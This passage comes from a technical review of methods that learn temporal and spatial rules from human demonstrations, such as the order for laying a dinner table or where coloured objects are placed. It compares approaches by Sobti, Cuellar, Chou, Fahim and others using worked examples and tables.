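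Ideally, the learner would score every possible layout by how informative a demonstration in it is likely to be. But six regions on a coarse grid already allow about 53 billion layouts. Sobti and colleagues therefore choose an order first and build the layout around it:

1. Show random layouts until the posterior is confident about which regions people must visit and which they must avoid.
2. Rank the pairwise orderings, such as "red before blue", by their support in the current posterior.
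3. Reverse the best-supported ordering and add the result to a list. Continue down the ranking until a reversed ordering would contradict the list, or until a random draw ends the process.
4. Pick a random sequence of diamonds that obeys every ordering on the list.
5. Place the rectangles, the starting point and the last diamond at random. Compute the shortest path from the start to the last diamond, put the other diamonds along it in the chosen sequence, and shift the positions slightly.
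6. Record a demonstration in this layout, update the posterior and return to step 2.

Suppose the first demonstration visits red, blue, green and yellow, in that order. It supports six pairwise orderings, and reversing them all gives yellow, green, blue, red. If the rule requires no order, someone who follows the short path will visit the diamonds in this reversed order and refute all six orderings at once.

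If the rule requires red before blue, the person has to make a detour, which is strong evidence for the rule. If someone without the rule would take the short path nine times in ten, a detour should favour the rule by 10 to 1. But the likelihood favours "red before blue" by the same factor of 2 whether the layout made that order convenient or awkward.

Scene design also avoids a drawback of active queries, since the robot does not have to perform the doubtful behaviour itself.

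### Twenty people and 600 routes

Sobti and colleagues recruited 20 students with little knowledge of robotics and divided them into four groups, each with its own rule. Every student gave ten demonstrations in an unchanged scene, ten in random scenes and ten in designed scenes, for a total of 600.

One rule fixed the order of all four diamonds, so only one sequence was acceptable and the learner did well in all three conditions. When the rule required no order, people in the unchanged scene gave very similar demonstrations, and the learner inferred orderings that did not exist. It did much better with random scenes and better still with designed ones. When the third rule required blue before green, the learner failed to converge with the unchanged scene and improved slowly with random scenes. Results were similar for the fourth rule, which required blue before both green and yellow. With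 designed scenes, the learner reached a low error within ten demonstrations for all four rules. The paper plots error curves but does not give a single figure for how many demonstrations were saved.

Its error measure compares the sets of traces that two formulas accept, not their clauses. If the rule requires no order, adding one unnecessary ordering constraint cuts the number of accepted sequences from 24 to 12, which gives an error of 0.5. The similarity score from 2018 would still be 6/7, or 0.86.

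The 2018 method relies on varied demonstrations, so the unchanged scene is its least favourable setting. Random scenes are the fairer comparison, and designed scenes outperformed those too, although only five people tested each rule. Some participants broke their rule by mistake, which made the estimates fluctuate, but they still ended up closer to the true rule than the baselines did.

Designed scenes expose habits that come from convenience, but they can miss other habits. Someone who lays the fork first because their parents always did may walk around the table to do so, and the learner would still mistake that habit for a rule.

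### Measuring how often a rule holds by chance

Cuellar, Siu and Shah (2025), in *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration*, replaced the coin-flip assumption with a measurement. Their rules concern where objects end up, not the order in which people place them, so they use a spatial language called PARCC instead of LTL. A PARCC clause might require every blue object to be north of every red one, or every red object to touch another red object on some side.

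The learner first lists the clauses that hold in all demonstrations, leaving out any that a clause already on the list implies. It then creates 100 scrambled arrangements by copying demonstrations and moving every object to a random position. For each clause, it measures r, the fraction of the relevant objects that satisfy the clause in the scrambled arrangements. If the demonstrations contain m such objects in total, the estimated probability that they all satisfy the clause by accident is

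p = rᵐ

The learner never sets r below 0.01, and it keeps the clause if p is less than 0.05. For example, eight demonstrations with three red objects each give m = 24:

| Scrambled objects that satisfy the clause | p | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10⁻²⁴ | Keep |
| 50% | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | Keep |
| 85% | 0.02 | Keep |
| 90% | 0.08 | Drop |
| 98% | 0.62 | Drop |

Under the coin-flip assumption, all five clauses would gain the same factor of 2 from each demonstration, or 256 in total.

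Cuellar and colleagues took this idea from the maximum-entropy likelihood of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, who had measured chance rates for rules about crossing a grid. That earlier search had to measure rates for only 172 of its 930 candidate rules. When two rules accept the same demonstrations and one is stricter, the stricter rule always scores at least as high, so the program can skip the other. The program took about 95 seconds to recover the intended rule, which forbids recharging while wet, from five demonstrations.

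The 2025 method still assumes independence, but between objects instead of clauses. That assumption is not quite right either, because touching is mutual. If there are only two red objects, either both touch a red object or neither does, so the chance that both do is r, not r². The error exaggerates the evidence, but it changes the decision only for clauses near the cutoff.

A more serious limitation is that scrambling can rule out accidents but not habits. If someone habitually puts the blue objects at the top, random placement will hardly ever reproduce the pattern, so the clause will pass. For 15 of their participants, Cuellar and colleagues also tried a second baseline that could help, replacing the scrambled arrangements with 100 that other people had made before seeing any patterns. If most people put blue at the top unprompted, r is high and the clause drops out. For the dinner table,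 this would mean recording how people lay the fork and spoon when nobody has given them a rule. This baseline would catch habits that many people share, but not habits particular to one person.

### What people demonstrated and what they wrote

Unlike the dinner-table study, the 2025 study also asked people to state their rules. The experimenters used 12 rules to generate eight arrangements of red, green and blue objects in a box. Each of the 35 participants looked for patterns in these arrangements and then made eight new arrangements that followed the patterns. They described the patterns in their own words and, after an introduction to PARCC, wrote them as a formula.

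The table gives the average share of participants for whom each rule appeared:

| Type of rule (three of each) | Inferred from demonstrations | Own words | Written in PARCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One colour lies north or east of another | 100% | 94% | 83% |
| Objects touch others of the same colour | 100% | 83% | 20% |
| Objects sit in corners formed by walls or other objects | 90% | 63% | 7% |
| Objects are inside the box | 80% | 3% | 2% |
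| **All twelve** | **92%** | **61%** | **28%** |

On average, the learner recovered 11 of the 12 rules from a person's demonstrations, while the person's own description contained about 7. Some descriptions were also vague. Several people wrote that objects "clustered" around a corner, but some of these people always placed the objects against the walls, while others only placed them nearby.

The gap may exist because people leave out rules that seem too obvious to mention, such as keeping objects inside a box they are packing, or because they satisfied some rules without noticing, by copying tidy examples. From a written description alone, a reader cannot tell an obvious rule from an unnoticed habit, because people mention neither. Neider and Roy describe recent work that uses large language models to translate plain descriptions into temporal logic, but even a faithful translation would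 give a learner only the rules that people wrote down.

Cuellar and colleagues then showed each participant two computer-generated arrangements, one based on the inferred formula and one on the PARCC formula that the participant had written. Participants tended to agree that the first matched their demonstrations and to disagree that the second did. This comparison is biased towards the inferred formula, because participants had only just learned PARCC. The study included no arrangement based on the participants' own words, which covered more than twice as many rules.

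The ratings are also a poor test for surplus rules, because a formula with accidental extra clauses would produce an arrangement that looked even more like the participant's own. The table shows how many of the 12 rules the learner found, but not how many others it added. Accidental rules were a risk because the learner checked about 49,000 clauses per participant without correcting for the number of tests. It is reassuring, though, that the learner returned exactly the same rules for every participant when it used a looser template and checked about 470,000 clauses.

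Ratings were similar for the scrambled and human baselines (p = 0.87), but groups of 20 and 15 people are too small to show that the baselines are equivalent. People probably have fewer shared habits about coloured rectangles than about cutlery, so the choice of baseline could matter more when the task is setting a dinner table.

Before measuring any chance rate, the 2025 learner discards every clause that even one demonstration violates, so one careless placement can delete a true rule. *Differentiable SpaTiaL* (2026) applies the same filter to 30 demonstrations of a pick-and-place task with three obstacles. Of the spatial relations that hold in all 30, it keeps the two with the largest safety margin for each obstacle and stage of the task. A large margin does not show that anyone intended the relation, because almost any path will pass well to one side of an obstacle in a corner of the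 workspace.

### The shortest formula that fits

Many other methods return the shortest formula consistent with the examples. This guards against overfitting when there are both good and bad examples, because a long enough formula could list the differences between them. But Neider and Roy point out that when there are only good examples, the shortest formula is *true*, the equivalent of the empty formula.

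The size principle leads to the opposite choice. Suppose five people place the fork before the spoon, and a sixth places the spoon first. In the table below, size is the number of distinct subformulas, as in Neider and Roy. The scores use the complexity-based likelihood, with ε as a log penalty, and omit the priors.

| Formula | Size | Score after five fork-first demonstrations | Score after the spoon-first one |
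|---|---|---|---|
| true | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| F spoon | 2 | 32 | 64 |
| F fork ∧ F spoon | 5 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| F fork ∧ F spoon ∧ (¬spoon U fork) | 8 | 32,768 | 8 |

A method that looks for the shortest formula returns *true* both before and after the sixth demonstration, because it had not learned an order that the demonstration could contradict. The complexity-based learner first picks the longest formula, then drops the ordering after this one exception.

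Labelling the sixth demonstration as unacceptable would rule out *true*, but the shortest formula could still be wrong. If everyone placed their first piece one step after the start, the formula *X fork* ("the fork is in place at the next step") separates the good examples from the bad one. It has size 2, while *¬spoon U fork* has size 4, so the shortest formula describes a coincidence of timing. A learner allowed to misclassify a quarter of the examples can also still return *true*, which gets only one of the six wrong.

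*Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (2022) has the user set a maximum formula size, and the learner looks for a formula within that limit such that no other formula within the limit is stricter. Gaglione, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Temporal Logic Properties*, describe this as a balance between conciseness and specificity. If the learner could use only the clauses in the table and a maximum size of 6, it would return *F spoon ∧ (¬spoon U fork)* after five fork-first demonstrations, which means the same as the longest formula in the table. After the spoon-first demonstration it would return *F fork ∧ F spoon*, because its formula has to fit every example. The size limit acts partly as a prior, and a larger limit leaves more room for the formula to include habits.

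In *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2020), Glen Chou, Necmiye Ozay and Dmitry Berenson assume that demonstrators try to keep some cost low, such as path length, while obeying the rule. The learner proposes a formula and searches for a lower-cost execution that satisfies it. If one exists, the rule presumably forbids it, so the learner looks for a new formula that excludes it. A detour can therefore rule out the formula *true*, which allows every execution, without any bad examples. Neider and Roy list the method in the later journal version as sound and complete, but not as guaranteed to return a shortest formula.

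Sobti and colleagues note that the search stops when a demonstration is already as efficient as possible, even if the current formula contains needless restrictions. The scenes they designed would help, because they make people choose between taking the efficient route and following the supposed rule.

*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) also uses the demonstrator's incentives, but without a formula template. It sets up a game in which a genetic algorithm proposes temporal constraints and a reinforcement learner maximises the task reward while obeying them. The method outperformed earlier ones on four tasks and transferred to a real robot putting a peg into a shallow hole. As with Chou's method, a habit that reduces the demonstrator's reward can still be mistaken for a rule.

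### When the recording may be wrong

The methods above treat each recording as accurate, whereas the July 2026 method of Fahim and colleagues allows for up to k wrong truth values in each trace. The learner therefore considers every trace within Hamming distance k of the recording, meaning every trace of the same length that differs from it in at most k truth values. A dinner-table trace with nine propositions and nine steps has 81 truth values, which gives 82 possible traces for k = 1 and 3,322 for k = 2.

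At least one of these possible traces has to satisfy the formula if the recording is acceptable, or violate it if the recording is unacceptable. The learner looks for the shortest formula that meets this condition for all but a preset fraction of the recordings.

This makes the learner much more tolerant of exceptions. If the spoon goes down before the fork in a recording, changing one value so that the fork is already in place at the first step makes *¬spoon U fork* true. The same change works for any recording, so with k = 1 no acceptable demonstration can refute a single ordering clause, however many people put the spoon first. A sensor is unlikely to report a fork in place before anyone has touched it and then show it disappearing, but Hamming distance counts all changes equally. "Always" clauses are harder to satisfy this way. If a hand stays too close to the centrepiece for three steps,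 the learner has to change three values.

In their main test, Fahim and colleagues used the rule that whenever a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning (AC) must be on at the next step. In LTL this is *G((hot ∧ occupied) → X AC)*. They generated good and bad traces from the rule, corrupted some values, and let each learner misclassify up to 25% of the traces. Their baseline was the noisy-label method of Gaglione, Neider and colleagues, which they modified so that users could name propositions the formula had to include.

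| Corrupted values | Modified older method | Seconds | New method | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC, steps 3–4 | G(AC → F occupied) | 2.3 | G(AC → occupied) | 16.7 |
| hot, steps 1–4 | G(AC → occupied) | 0.9 | G(AC → occupied) | 27.2 |
| occupied, steps 2–3 | AC → G occupied | 0.8 | G(AC → occupied) | 6.5 |
| occupied, steps 3–4 | (F AC) U occupied | 0.8 | ((F occupied U AC) → AC) → G AC | 73.1 |

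Neither method recovered the rule. The new method usually returned a formula saying that the air conditioning is on only when the room is occupied, which reverses the direction of the rule and leaves out the temperature and the delay. Fahim and colleagues acknowledge the reversal but consider their formulas closer to the intended behaviour. They leave a numerical measure of closeness to future work.

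They also tested six other rules, and again neither method found any of them exactly. They report that the new method recovered part of the temporal structure in five cases. But two of its six formulas contain no temporal operator, so it recovered part of the structure in at most four, the same number as for the modified older method. For *G ¬x₀* ("x₀ is never true"), for example, both methods returned *¬x₀*, which applies only to the first step. The new method took up to 30.5 seconds on these rules, and the older one took at most 6.

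Corrupted data cannot fully explain these misses, because the corruption stayed within the distance that the learner allowed for. The original trace was therefore always among the possibilities, and the true rule fitted every example. The learner returned a different formula because it was no larger than the true rule and fitted well enough. For example, the air-conditioning rule has size 7, while *G(AC → occupied)* has size 4. The true rule needed no misclassification allowance, so setting the limit to zero instead of 25% might have eliminated some of the wrong formulas.

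A Bayesian learner could allow for recording errors without a fixed k. If a sensor gets one value in a hundred wrong, each value that must be changed to make a recording fit a rule should lower the rule's likelihood by a factor of about 100. The learner would then treat a single spoon-first recording among many fork-first ones as a probable error, but several would count heavily against a fork-first rule.
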